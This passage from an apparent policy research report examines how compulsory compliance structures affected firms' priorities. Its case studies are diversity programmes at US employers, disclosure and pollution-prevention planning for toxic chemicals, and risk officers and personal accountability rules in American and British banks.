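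Firms chose which programmes to adopt, so the estimates could reflect a new chief executive who cared about equality and would have promoted more women anyway. To check for this, Kalev and colleagues looked for changes two and three years before adoption that might point to a hidden cause, and they repeated the analysis using only firms that adopted a given programme at some point. The results held up, which makes the findings more credible, though still less convincing than if programmes had been assigned to firms at random.

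The data are also weak evidence about top management, because the government's category of "managers" covered everyone above first-line supervisor, and most of the women and black employees who entered it probably did so near the bottom. The study shows that some structures affected ordinary promotion decisions, but not that boards or chief executives gave equality more weight when it was costly.

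### Why responsibility did better than training

Kalev and colleagues attribute the difference to who is responsible for the goal. Line managers have production quotas and financial targets to meet, so they easily neglect a shared aim that is no one's main job. A committee or a full-time officer keeps checking the numbers and can propose changes to how the firm recruits and promotes. Committees usually include people from several departments, who can take a decision back to their colleagues and follow it up.

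Training is supposed to work by changing what managers believe. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007), Kalev said people wrongly assume that the way to solve a problem is "just to reverse the cause". Even if prejudice contributes to inequality, a course may not remove it, and a manager who leaves the course with better intentions may not promote different people. The course also leaves the firm's recruitment channels and promotion criteria unchanged. Some research suggests that training can provoke resentment or make people more conscious of stereotypes, which might explain the fall for black women.

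Federal law did not generally require employers to run diversity training, and the compulsion to attend mostly came from employers. Of the courses, 80% covered the law and nearly all had a live instructor. Attendance was mandatory in 70% of the workplaces that trained their managers, so the disappointing estimate largely measures what compulsory courses achieve. Because Kalev and colleagues did not report separate results for voluntary courses, the estimate does not prove that making attendance compulsory caused the disappointing results.

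Training had better results at federal contractors, which faced government scrutiny, than at other firms. After contractors introduced training, the odds of being a manager rose by about 11% for white women and 9% for black men. At other firms, the odds fell by about 9% for white women and 11% for black women. Kalev and colleagues suggest that firms under scrutiny take such programmes more seriously and usually put someone in charge of compliance. Training also worked better for white women in workplaces that already had a plan, a committee or dedicated staff.

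Being a contractor did not by itself increase the share of women or black employees in management. If anything, black women did slightly worse after their employer won a contract, perhaps because firms made an effort before bidding and relaxed afterwards. The effect of the legal duty seems to have depended on what firms did in response and how closely the government checked.

These findings are more favourable to compliance offices than Edelman's theory predicts. An earlier study by Edelman and Stephen Petterson found that equal-opportunity departments did not increase workforce diversity on their own, but they expanded recruitment programmes that did. Kalev and colleagues found gains from full-time staff even after allowing for such recruitment. The theory and the findings are compatible if some offices had influence and others were for show, since an average would combine the two kinds.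 The survey recorded whether a workplace had diversity staff but not whom they reported to or what they could stop, so it cannot show whether the gains depended on the authority and access to top management that the 1971 rule required.

### Government reviews, with and without sanctions

The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which supervised federal contractors, could inspect any of them. In a compliance review, officials examined how the firm recruited, hired and promoted people, compared its progress with the firm's own plan, and asked for changes. They could seek back pay for workers whom the firm had treated unfairly or bar it from future contracts. A lawsuit, by contrast, gives a firm a financial reason to avoid discrimination but leaves it to work out how.

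Kalev and Dobbin compared the two, using a slightly larger sample of 814 workplaces from the same survey. They also made use of a change in policy after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, when the agency carried out more reviews with about half the staff. It barred four contractors in the fiscal years 1981 to 1985, compared with 13 in 1977 to 1980, and the number of people who received back pay fell from 4,336 in 1980 to 499 in 1986. The contractors' legal duty did not change, but the reviews were quicker, less intrusive and much less likely to cost them anything.

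The table converts Kalev and Dobbin's estimates into changes in the odds of being a manager and again omits those that were not statistically significant. Their "1970s" ended in 1980, their "1980s" ran from 1981 to 1992, and their "1990s" from 1993 to 2002.

| First review and period of effect | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed in the 1970s, effect in the 1970s | +29% | – | +25% |
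| Reviewed in the 1970s, effect in the 1980s | +33% | +19% | +26% |
| Reviewed in the 1970s, effect in the 1990s | +37% | +30% | +24% |
| Reviewed in the 1980s, effect in the 1980s | +13% | – | +6% |
| Reviewed in the 1980s, effect in the 1990s | – | – | – |
| Reviewed in the 1990s, effect in the 1990s | – | – | – |

Workplaces that had their first review in the 1970s were still promoting more women and black men two decades later. Kalev and Dobbin think the early reviews changed personnel routines, which then continued without further pressure. They controlled for the number of later reviews, so repeated inspection is unlikely to explain all of the lasting effect. In a workplace where white women had been 15% of managers, a first review in the 1970s raised their share by about four percentage points on average, and one in the 1980s by about one point.

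Lawsuits had weaker but steadier effects. After each additional suit, the odds rose by about 2% for white women, black women and black men. The change of president made little difference, as expected, because a new administration can instruct an agency at once but replaces judges slowly. But after a first lawsuit in the 1980s, the odds for black women and black men were lower in the 1990s. Some researchers suspect that employers sued over a dismissal become wary of hiring people who might also sue.

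The size of the contrast between decades is uncertain. Firms that the government first reviewed in the 1970s may have had the most obvious faults, which were also the easiest to correct. Nearly a fifth of the personnel managers who reported a review could not date the first one, so Kalev and Dobbin estimated the year. The results were slightly stronger when they left out these estimates. Reviews also became more frequent in the 1980s while their effect shrank, which is hard to explain if an inspector's visit is enough to change a firm. What the inspector could demand and the consequences of refusing probably mattered more.

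### What firms keep when the pressure ends

The Reagan years are a partial test of whether the programmes had won acceptance inside firms, because inspectors became less demanding. Most employers kept the programmes. Personnel managers told Kalev and colleagues that their workplaces had rarely discontinued one, and in 2002, 63% still had an affirmative action plan. Kelly and Dobbin credit the specialists whom firms had hired in the 1970s. By then the programmes had supporters inside the firm, and the specialists recast affirmative action as diversity management, a business practice with its own justification.

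The activity outlasted the pressure that had created it, which is a kind of legitimation. Kalev and colleagues also found no sign that the programmes worked less well after 1980 than before. But the specialists' interest in keeping their jobs would have had much the same effect, and a programme can last for years because it costs little and nobody objects to it. Lawsuits also remained a threat, which gave firms another reason to keep a visible office. The programmes' survival is weaker evidence of strategic standing than the lasting change in promotions at firms that had faced a demanding review.

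In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the 1965 executive order on which contractors' affirmative action duties for women and minorities rested, ending a duty that had survived under Reagan. But the new order also required contractors to certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law, and a false certification could expose them to heavy damages. A firm that closed its diversity office soon afterwards may have kept it only to comply with the old rule, or may have valued it but closed it because the lawyers were worried.

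The number of offices that closed is therefore a poor measure of what firms had come to value. Some activities became optional for contractors without becoming especially risky, and these help to separate the effect of losing the mandate from the effect of the new legal risk. Firms could still analyse who applied for jobs and who won promotion, publish clear promotion criteria, and maintain a grievance procedure, and the Civil Rights Act still gave them a reason to do so. If contractors dropped this work, the loss of the mandate would be the more likely explanation. Mentoring or networking programmes restricted to women or minorities carried much more of the new legal risk, so a firm might have abandoned them even if its executives thought they worked.

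Researchers could also compare contractors with firms that had no federal contracts, which lost no duty in 2025 but faced some of the same legal and political pressure. Larger cuts among contractors would suggest that the mandate had kept programmes in place. Even this comparison is imperfect, because contractors also had to sign the certification. Researchers would need to track what staff do rather than their titles, since American firms kept programmes under new names in the 1980s.

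## Compulsory reporting and compulsory planning for toxic chemicals in the United States

American employers sent annual workforce reports to the government, which kept individual firms' figures confidential. By contrast, a 1986 federal law required manufacturers to publish the amounts of toxic chemicals they released. It did not require them to release less. Some states also made plants write plans for preventing pollution, but did not make them carry the plans out.

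### The Toxics Release Inventory

The reporting duty, known as the Toxics Release Inventory, was part of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Congress passed the Act after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) reports that Congress added the inventory at the last minute and few people noticed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and most environmental groups took little interest, because publishing information seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by strict penalties.

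Each year, a manufacturing plant had to report how many pounds of each listed chemical it released into the air, water, land or underground wells. The first list had about 300 chemicals. Plants with fewer than ten full-time employees were exempt, as were plants that manufactured or processed no more than 25,000 pounds of listed chemicals or otherwise used no more than 10,000 pounds. The EPA put the reports in a public database. Plants could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, which kept costs down but made the figures less accurate.

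Most of the releases were legal. The journalist Cristine Russell looked at a sample of the first reports and found that almost every type of business released large, often "staggering", amounts. Companies replied that they complied with existing law, and critics answered that many toxic chemicals, especially those released into the air, had no specific limits. Compliance was therefore a poor defence against the bad publicity. To report a lower figure, a company had to release less or change how it counted.

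### From the plant to the chief executive

Graham and Miller attribute much of the inventory's influence on managers to its format. Executives had to add up the figures and sign off on the annual reports, so they had to consider pollution from all their plants together, often for the first time. The totals were far larger than anyone had expected. In 1985 the congressman Henry Waxman had estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies had denounced the figure as paranoia. Their first reports totalled 2.7 billion pounds, more than 30 times as much.

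The press and investors both reacted. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied the publication of the data in June 1989 and found that higher pollution figures attracted more press coverage. On the first day, the companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* cites an average loss of 1.20% over six days. Such studies measure abnormal returns:

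abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the movement of the whole market

Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the firms whose share prices fell most on the day the information became public later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This is consistent with executives responding to the fall in share price. But these firms may also have had the most waste that was cheap to eliminate, in which case they might have cut more anyway. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, was convinced that the inventory had improved firms' performance, but said researchers did not fully understand how. He warned against assuming that other disclosure schemes would do the same.

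There is also a statistical problem with the share-price studies. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, points out that the EPA published every company's data on the same day, so unrelated news that day could have moved many of the shares together. Earlier researchers had treated the companies as independent. If *n* companies have returns with variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then:

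variance of the average return = (σ² / *n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With 100 companies and a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is almost six times what it would be if they were independent, so a fall that looked statistically clear could easily be chance. When Bui corrected for this, she found no significant fall for petroleum companies. Her finding covers only one industry, but it makes the average loss in 1989 less certain. The problem affects Konar and Cohen's result less, because that result depends on differences between firms, and news that affected all firms equally would not change which ones fell most.

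A lower share price does not necessarily lead to less pollution either. *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues, 2026) studied an unexpected change in federal guidelines that let shareholders bring more climate proposals to a vote. Shares in high-carbon companies had abnormal returns of −1.6%, yet the companies showed no sign of cutting emissions or toxic releases, or of investing more in clean technology. They spent more time talking to the proposals' sponsors and other interested groups. By contrast, *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2021) found that companies targeted by environmental activist investors reduced their toxic releases and spent more on equipment for that purpose. Investors may need to press a particular company for changes, since its executives cannot tell from a general fall in share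 prices what they should do.

Executives also paid attention to their competitors. Cohen writes that many corporate environmental managers told him they watched rivals' disclosures closely to see how their own company ranked. *Industry Environmental Goal Statements*, a planning document from the chemical company Vista, lists the targets other companies had published, including a 50% cut at Union Carbide and a 90% cut at Monsanto. *Companies Agree to Cut Toxic Emissions* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990) reports that by October 1990, nine large companies had promised the EPA to cut toxic air emissions at 40 chemical plants by almost 83%. This resembles the mimetic pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described, except that each company could now check its rivals' progress in a public database.

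### Monsanto's promise to cut air emissions by 90%

In 1988 Monsanto, one of the largest American chemical companies, announced it would cut its toxic air emissions worldwide by 90% from their 1987 level by the end of 1992. It already met federal standards, according to Holmes (1991), and its chief executive, Richard Mahoney, called the cut only an initial goal.

Monsanto circulated its *Environmental Annual Review Questions and Answers* (1994) to staff in June 1995 to help them answer questions from outside. The document reports a 90% reduction worldwide, but only 81% in the United States. The company left about 1.5 million pounds of hydrogen chloride from boilers out of the count, on the ground that the 1987 baseline covered only production processes. The programme cost about $130 million and brought only small savings in materials and disposal costs.

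Monsanto wrote these answers to defend its record, and they are not an independent audit. But it volunteered that the American result fell short and that the programme barely paid for itself, which a company that wanted only to look good would probably not have done. If the figures are roughly right, top management spent a large sum on cuts that no law required, which is one of the clearer signs that it treated them as a priority.

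The company gave several reasons. It wanted to keep all its plants off the government's lists of top polluters. Its Pensacola plant was among Florida's largest emitters of toxic air pollutants in the 1990 inventory, according to *Monsanto Chemical Company*. It also preferred to choose its own methods before regulators imposed theirs, and expected an advantage over competitors that waited. So the publicity worked partly because executives thought stricter laws might follow.

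Monsanto was concerned more about the published number than about danger. About three-quarters of its toxic releases and transfers in 1993 went into deep underground wells, a method the company considered safe. But it promised to virtually stop injecting hazardous chemicals by the end of 1999, because "the numbers were substantial" and the public expected it. If Monsanto was right about the wells, its ranking had led it to spend money on a minor hazard.

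Monsanto was also slower to make cuts that would disrupt its business more. Its scientists had developed a cleaner way to make 4-ADPA, an industrial chemical, but using it at full scale meant building a new plant and writing off the old one. In 1995 the company was still studying its options. Its environmental spending had fallen by then, which it attributed to the end of the rush to install equipment before the 1992 deadline. Publicity had persuaded top management to pay for equipment at existing plants, but not yet to replace a working plant.

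### Real reductions and changes on paper

From 1988 to 1999, the releases that manufacturers reported fell by 46%. Some of this decline came from changes in reporting. Graham and Miller explain that a plant could describe an activity as recycling one year and the next year as recovery within the production process, which it did not have to report. They cite a study that attributed half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 to such reporting changes. Changes in reporting could also raise the figures. In 1994 the paper industry adopted new estimating methods that multiplied some mills' reported methanol emissions by ten.

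Monsanto's 1993 figures show how much counting rules could matter. The amount of waste it reported to the government as going into wells fell by about 15 million pounds. By the company's own count, which kept to the January 1990 rules, the amount rose by about 13 million pounds. The EPA had changed how it counted ammonia, and a unit that had been idle for half of 1992 was running again.

Plants could also improve their published figures by cutting their use of a chemical just enough to avoid having to report it. Suppose a plant used 11,000 pounds of a solvent, its only listed chemical, and released 4,000 pounds of it. If the plant cut its use to 10,000 pounds, it would no longer have to report, and its published releases would fall to zero. It would still release about 3,600 pounds if it released the same share as before. A manager could also replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one,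 whether or not the substitute was safer.

Many real reductions had little to do with publicity. Three paper mills accounted for 40% of the national fall in toxic discharges to surface water. One had closed, another had cut production because of weak demand, and the third had installed equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA. In 1990, Congress also passed new controls on toxic air emissions, which help explain why releases into the air had fallen 61% by 1999.

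Bui's study of petroleum refineries is useful here because refineries have little scope to switch to unlisted materials. They became much cleaner after 1987, and neither substitution nor a change in products explained the improvement. But Bui concluded that much of it was a by-product of conventional limits on other air pollutants. She thought that if disclosure contributed, it was probably because state and local governments used the data to write stricter rules.

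Disclosure may also have reduced pollution by encouraging conventional regulation, even where it did not change what executives wanted. According to Graham and Miller, the huge early totals strengthened the case for the 1990 controls. The full 46% fall is a poor measure of how far companies came to prioritise reducing pollution. But voluntary spending on the scale of Monsanto's is hard to dismiss as an accounting change.

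The plants with the largest releases also seem to have done more to cut them. Between 1995 and 1997, plants that had reported at least 100,000 pounds cut their total by 7%, while plants below that level increased theirs by 4%. Managers of plants near the top of a published ranking had more reason to act. But as with India's most generous companies, some plants may have been in the high group only because of one unusual year, which would exaggerate the contrast.

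### State laws that required a plan

State planning laws required plants to study their pollution as well as quantify it. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, calls this management-based regulation. Each plant must review its production processes and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk, but the government does not prescribe a technology or a result. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe a similar private scheme, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Its managers must assess accident risks, write an emergency plan and train staff, but need not reach any set level of safety.

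A manager can learn something from writing such a plan even if nobody enforces it. To explain where a chemical goes, someone has to trace it from delivery to drain, and may find that the company pays both to buy it and to dispose of it. Monsanto did this with chlorine in its existing process for making 4-ADPA, where the chlorine served only to cause a reaction and then washed out as waste. Fortune (1993) describes workers and supervisors who changed some pipes and equipment and made sure valves were shut. They eliminated 60% of the waste that had gone to landfill, which saved $310,000 a year in fees, and more efficient production saved another $420,000.

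These savings depended on people who knew the plant, and a manager could have made many of the changes without asking head office. A planning duty can therefore reduce pollution without changing the chief executive's view of it. An executive who saw the company's total releases could also immediately ask why a competitor's were lower, but fifty plant-level plans gave no single figure to compare.

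Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, tested a broader group of state pollution-prevention programmes. They followed nearly 6,500 manufacturing plants from 1988 to 2003 and used the differences in when states started their programmes to estimate the effect. The programmes reduced the average plant's annual toxic releases by 11% to 15%. This estimate does not isolate the effect of having to write a plan, because the programmes included technical advice, grants, awards, reporting fees and penalties for failing to report.

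These results suggest that a plan is most likely to matter where easy improvements remain and inspectors can check that the plan is used, not only that it exists. Technical advice reduced only chemicals that conventional regulation did not already cover, where plants presumably still had easy improvements to make. Fees and penalties changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

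### Why the effect could fade

Reported releases fell by 37% between 1988 and 1993, but by only 10% over the next five years. EPA officials said the decline slowed because manufacturers had made the quick and inexpensive changes first, and because a growing economy then raised production. Graham and Miller add that executives who acted because of the inventory mainly wanted to stay off the next list of top polluters. Better cleaning, maintenance and simple substitutions could achieve that within a year, but a new process would take longer. In 1999 only about 23% of manufacturing plants reported any effort to reduce waste at its source.

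A duty to plan could become less effective for the same reason, since the first review of a factory finds problems such as leaking valves and leaves fewer for the next review to find. Attention may also lapse once staff can resubmit an old plan with new dates.

These explanations have different implications for a legislator. A plant that has used up its cheap options keeps its earlier reductions, and the law has done most of what it could. But if managers have stopped paying attention, valves start to leak again and releases rise.

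When a study compares plants under a duty with plants elsewhere, the measured effect can shrink because the other plants catch up. If covered plants cut their releases from 100 units to 70 and keep them there, and plants in other states take six years to make the same improvements, the measured effect falls from 30 units to zero over that period, although every plant is cleaner. Bui and Kapon found that knowledge from state programmes spread, mostly within industries rather than between neighbouring states. Researchers who see an effect disappear therefore need to check whether the covered plants got worse or the others got better.

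### When publication was enough to change behaviour

Publication seems to have mattered more than measurement. The United States later required thousands of industrial facilities to measure and report their greenhouse gas emissions, and Tomar (2023) found that they cut emissions by 7.9% after the government disclosed the data. Measurement alone did not appear to reduce emissions. Facilities used the disclosures to compare themselves with their peers, apparently because their owners worried about future legislation. Confidential reports to a regulator would not have allowed that comparison.

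Outsiders need comparable numbers to rank companies. They could rank polluters because companies reported pounds of chemicals on a standard form, but reporting duties on AI developers cannot yet provide comparable numbers for safety. The chemical rankings counted a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a carcinogen, so companies had no particular reason to reduce the most dangerous releases first. Journalists and officials tried to explain that the largest polluters were not necessarily the most harmful, with little success.

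Companies also needed a cheap way to improve. When a large metal recycler raised its prices between 1995 and 1997, some plants sent their metal waste to landfill instead. Between 1995 and 1998, disposal of metals on land rose by 185 million pounds, while the amount sent for recycling fell by 169 million. Landfill counted as a release, unlike recycling, so these plants accepted worse published figures to avoid the higher price.

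## Risk officers in American banks and personal accountability in British ones

The American laws on toxic chemicals made companies publish figures or write plans, but did not specify which executive had to act on them. Bank regulators made particular people responsible for risk. American rules require large banks to have a chief risk officer and a board committee on risk, and so rely on a specialist to argue for caution. British rules make each senior executive personally answerable for a stated part of the business, with the aim of making the people who run it more cautious themselves.

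### What a chief risk officer does

Banks make money by taking risks. They lend to people who may not repay, and they fund long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. The managers who take these risks often earn more when business grows, so many banks have separate staff, led by a chief risk officer, who measure the risks, set limits and report departments that exceed them. When SVB (2023), the parent company of Silicon Valley Bank, announced a new chief risk officer, it said the job included maintaining "a culture of risk management across the company".

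A chief risk officer's job may range from little more than compiling figures at one firm to having a say in every large deal at another. Mikes, a researcher at Harvard Business School, describes some risk departments that concentrate on measurement and others that distrust numbers and give top management scenarios and expert opinion instead. Risk experts also try to widen or narrow their own authority.

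### How the post became compulsory

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco, to restrain corporate wrongdoing and excessive risk-taking. Many commercial banks responded by appointing chief risk officers, according to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), which outlines an argument by the sociologist Frank Dobbin. The Act did not require them to do so, and at first they were reacting to general pressure.

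Binding rules came after the 2008 financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required larger banks to have a risk committee made up of directors. It did not explicitly require a chief risk officer, but the Federal Reserve, which supervises the parent companies of American banks, added one when it wrote the detailed rules. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, set out what the rules demanded:

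| | Board risk committee | Chief risk officer |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | Publicly traded, with assets of at least $10 billion | Assets of at least $50 billion |
| Main requirements | Separate committee with an independent chair, quarterly meetings, members who understand risk management and at least one expert | Experience in evaluating the bank's risks, and direct reporting to both the chief executive and the risk committee |
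| Deadline | July 2015 (January 2015 for banks above $50 billion) | January 2015 |

The reporting rule resembles the 1971 requirement that federal contractors give their affirmative action officers access to top management. In 2018 Congress loosened the rules and raised the threshold for a compulsory committee to $50 billion.

### Banks with risk officers held more derivatives

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the derivatives held by American banks from 1995 to 2010, when more banks were appointing chief risk officers but were not yet required to. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. A bank can use them to insure itself or to gamble. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complex and untested kinds of derivative.

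The University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, compared this to making a pyromaniac the fire warden. The comparison is unfair to the officers, who had professional reasons for what they did. Their training had taught them to maximise the return on each unit of risk, which is different from keeping risk low. A common way to calculate it is:

risk-adjusted return = expected profit ÷ capital held against unexpected losses

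Suppose a bank expects a profit of $12 million on a group of loans and holds $100 million of capital in case they go bad, a 12% return on that capital. It then pays $2 million for a derivative that compensates it if the borrowers default. According to its models, it now needs only $60 million of capital. The return, which the bank uses to measure its performance, rises to about 17%, and the bank can use the other $40 million to support new lending. But it has less capital behind the original loans, and it will be in trouble if the models are wrong or the seller of the derivative cannot pay.

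*The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, argued that risk experts wanted a role in increasing shareholder value, unlike most compliance specialists, who tend to exaggerate the danger of government sanctions to make themselves more important. In an American Sociological Association announcement of the study, Pernell said that the officers had "rebranded themselves" and set about reducing the financial cushions that banks kept as a margin for error. If so, the officers won influence by offering chief executives something they already wanted, and their higher standing did not make caution a higher priority.

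The other proposed explanation is that once a bank had appointed someone to worry about risk, its other managers policed themselves less. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for the way people who have just done something virtuous feel freer to behave badly, and Pernell and her colleagues suggested that organisations do something similar.

The two explanations call for different remedies. A bank could address the first by giving the officer a different goal, such as keeping losses in a bad year below a set level. This would not address the second, because traders could become less careful under a cautious officer just as easily as under an adventurous one. For that, the bank would have to keep the traders and their managers responsible for the risks they took.

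Also, the officers may not have caused the larger holdings. A bank that planned to trade more derivatives had good reason to hire a risk officer first, and would then have held more derivatives whatever the officer said. Some derivatives reduce risk, so larger holdings do not prove greater danger.

### Banks with stronger risk functions lost less

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, reached a more favourable conclusion about risk management. They studied the 74 largest American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, and gave each a yearly score for the strength of its risk function. The score combined six measures: whether the bank had a risk officer, how senior the officer was, how well paid the officer was, how that pay compared with the chief executive's, how experienced the board's risk committee was, and how active the committee was.

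They were mainly interested in tail risk, the danger of very large losses:

tail risk = −(average share return on the worst 5% of trading days in a year)

There are about a dozen of those days in a normal year, and a bank whose shares lost an average of 6% on them had a tail risk of 6%. The 2013 version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* reports that banks with higher scores before the crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. Across 1995 to 2010, higher scores were also followed by lower tail risk.

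A cautious board might both strengthen its risk staff and avoid dangerous loans, so a study could mistake the effect of the board's caution for the effect of the staff. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this by controlling for each bank's earlier level of risk. They also used changes at similar banks to predict changes in a bank's score, so that the estimate would depend less on that bank's own choices. This second method works only if events at similar banks affect the bank's risk solely through its risk function. If regulators had warned all of these banks, the warning could have led each one both to strengthen its staff and to sell risky assets.

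### What happened when the law forced the change

Neither study covers banks that were legally required to create the post. Balasubramanyan and colleagues looked for such banks among 94 publicly traded American banks from 2005 to 2015. Of the 52 banks large enough to need a risk committee, 38 already had one when Congress acted, so 14 had to create one. Of the 23 large enough to need a chief risk officer, 19 already had one, so only four had to appoint one.

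The researchers used difference-in-differences, as the Indian study of social spending did, to compare these banks with the ones that had acted earlier. They measured risk by how much a bank's share price varied from day to day. The committees had no significant effect. The officers seemed to increase risk by 23% of the typical bank's level. However, this result comes from four banks, and the comparison banks had become much riskier during the crisis, so their risk had further to fall afterwards. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the increase was no longer statistically significant. Overall, the study did not reliably detect an effect in either direction.

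A second test gave the same result for committees. The researchers compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it and found no difference in risk that they could attribute to the duty. The average number of times the word "risk" appeared in a bank's annual filings rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015, but it did not rise significantly more at the banks that had to make changes than at the others.

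Risk fell at nearly all the banks after 2010, partly because the crisis ended. But Dodd-Frank also brought in stress tests and trading restrictions, which applied whether or not a bank already had a risk officer. The comparison shows that the compulsory posts and committees added little, but it cannot show whether these other rules made both groups of banks safer.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues offer two explanations. After looking at their risks more closely, some banks may have decided they were taking too much risk and others too little, so the changes cancelled out. Or banks may have created the committee or the post without giving it any power.

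### Authority, pay and reporting line

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Pernell and her colleagues recorded whether a bank had a chief risk officer, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues recorded whether the law had forced it to appoint one. Ellul and Yerramilli recorded how strong the risk function was. An officer with a title but no real authority would count fully in the first two studies but add little to a bank's score in the third.

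Other research has found similar results. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that shares did better in 2007 and 2008 at banks where the risk officer reported to the board, but that having a risk committee made no difference. They also cite Hines and Peters, who concluded that the risk committees financial firms set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic. How a board uses its committee may matter more than whether it has one. *Risk governance*, a study of American banks after regulators had intervened, found that banks whose boards set out how much risk they would accept later performed significantly better.

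Authority alone is not enough, though. In Pernell's account, banks bought more derivatives on their risk officers' advice, so the officers must have had influence. A powerful officer who wants to bring risk up to the permitted limit could do more harm than a weak one. Much therefore depends on what the officer stands to gain. An officer whose bonus depends on this year's profit, and who answers only to a chief executive with the same kind of bonus, has little reason to oppose a profitable risk.

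The American rule dealt with half of this problem by requiring the officer to report to the board's committee as well as to the chief executive. Ellul and Yerramilli's score included the size of the officer's pay but not what it rewarded. A high score could describe an officer paid to prevent losses or one paid to help make profits, so it cannot be used to measure how much that difference matters.

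### Silicon Valley Bank's missing officer

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and its parent company had about $212 billion in assets when the bank failed in March 2023. After Congress loosened the rules in 2018, the full American standards for large banks applied only to those with at least $100 billion in assets, and banks that grew past that size had a long transition period. Supervisors found that Silicon Valley Bank's risk management was not good enough even for its earlier, smaller size.

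*Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, reports that supervisors and the bank both concluded that the chief risk officer lacked the experience to do the job at a large institution. The chief executive said in February 2022 that he intended to find a replacement. The officer left in April, and the search lasted until December. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk staff ran the department. In August, many of them were new and still making their first assessments.

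Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a breach of the rules, but chose not to because the bank was actively looking for someone with the right skills. This was reasonable in itself, since a hurried appointment might have produced another unqualified officer. But it let one of the largest banks in the country leave a required post empty for about eight months without a regulatory penalty.

The Federal Reserve concluded that Silicon Valley Bank's board put short-run profits ahead of effective risk management, and often treated the problems that supervisors raised as a compliance exercise. Yet the board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, Banking Dive reported, when the legal minimum was four. The amount of time on the board's agenda given to risk would therefore have been a misleading measure of its priorities.

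The bank's decisions support that judgement. Its bonds would lose value if interest rates rose, and it had exceeded its own limits on this risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded by changing its model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which did not reduce the risk. Around the same time it gave up derivatives that would have protected it against rising rates. Senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and took no account of risk. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the authorities closed the bank on 10 March.

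The vacancy probably did not cause the failure. The bank still had a chief risk officer when it bought many of the bonds and came to rely on large uninsured deposits, and that officer had also failed to notice that a year-long programme to improve risk management was not working. The vacancy is better evidence of how much the post mattered to the bank and its supervisors. The official account warrants some care because the Federal Reserve was judging its own supervision. It has since commissioned an outside firm, Starling, to conduct a new review. In the announcement, *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the Federal Reserve describes the first review as the work of its own staff, done quickly and with a limited scope.

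### Britain's named managers

In 2013 a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It argued that no one is accountable unless a particular individual is. The government responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which applied to banks from March 2016, fully to insurers from December 2018, and to most other financial firms from December 2019. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes the regime as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability.

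The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime. The PRA is responsible for the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA for how financial firms behave. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how the regime works. Each senior manager has a written statement of the duties they must answer for, and the firm draws up a map showing how the statements fit together. The regulators also list certain responsibilities, such as whistleblowing and the firm's culture, that each firm must assign to someone. A regulator must approve senior managers before they start.

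The regime covers a firm's chief executive, its heads of finance, operations and risk, and the directors who chair the board and its main committees. In 2020 PRA-regulated firms had about 7,850 such positions, roughly half as many as under the previous rules. Critics thought those rules had distracted regulators from the people who made the important decisions. Staff below this level who can take significant risks need a yearly certificate of fitness from their employer, and new employers must ask for references covering the past six years.

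Company law already gives directors a general duty to oversee the firm. The new regime also requires each senior manager to take "reasonable steps" to control the part of the business described in their statement, and regulators can fine a manager who does not. A disaster is not in itself a breach, because the test is what the manager did.

Suppose a bank plans to move its customers to a new computer system before the end of the year, and the head of operations learns that testing is behind schedule. Delay would cost money and annoy the chief executive. Going ahead without asking questions would put the head of operations at personal risk if the system failed. A third option is to commission a report from consultants, record the discussion in the minutes and then go ahead. Whether the duty changes the decision depends largely on whether a regulator would accept the third option as reasonable.

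### What firms told the regulator

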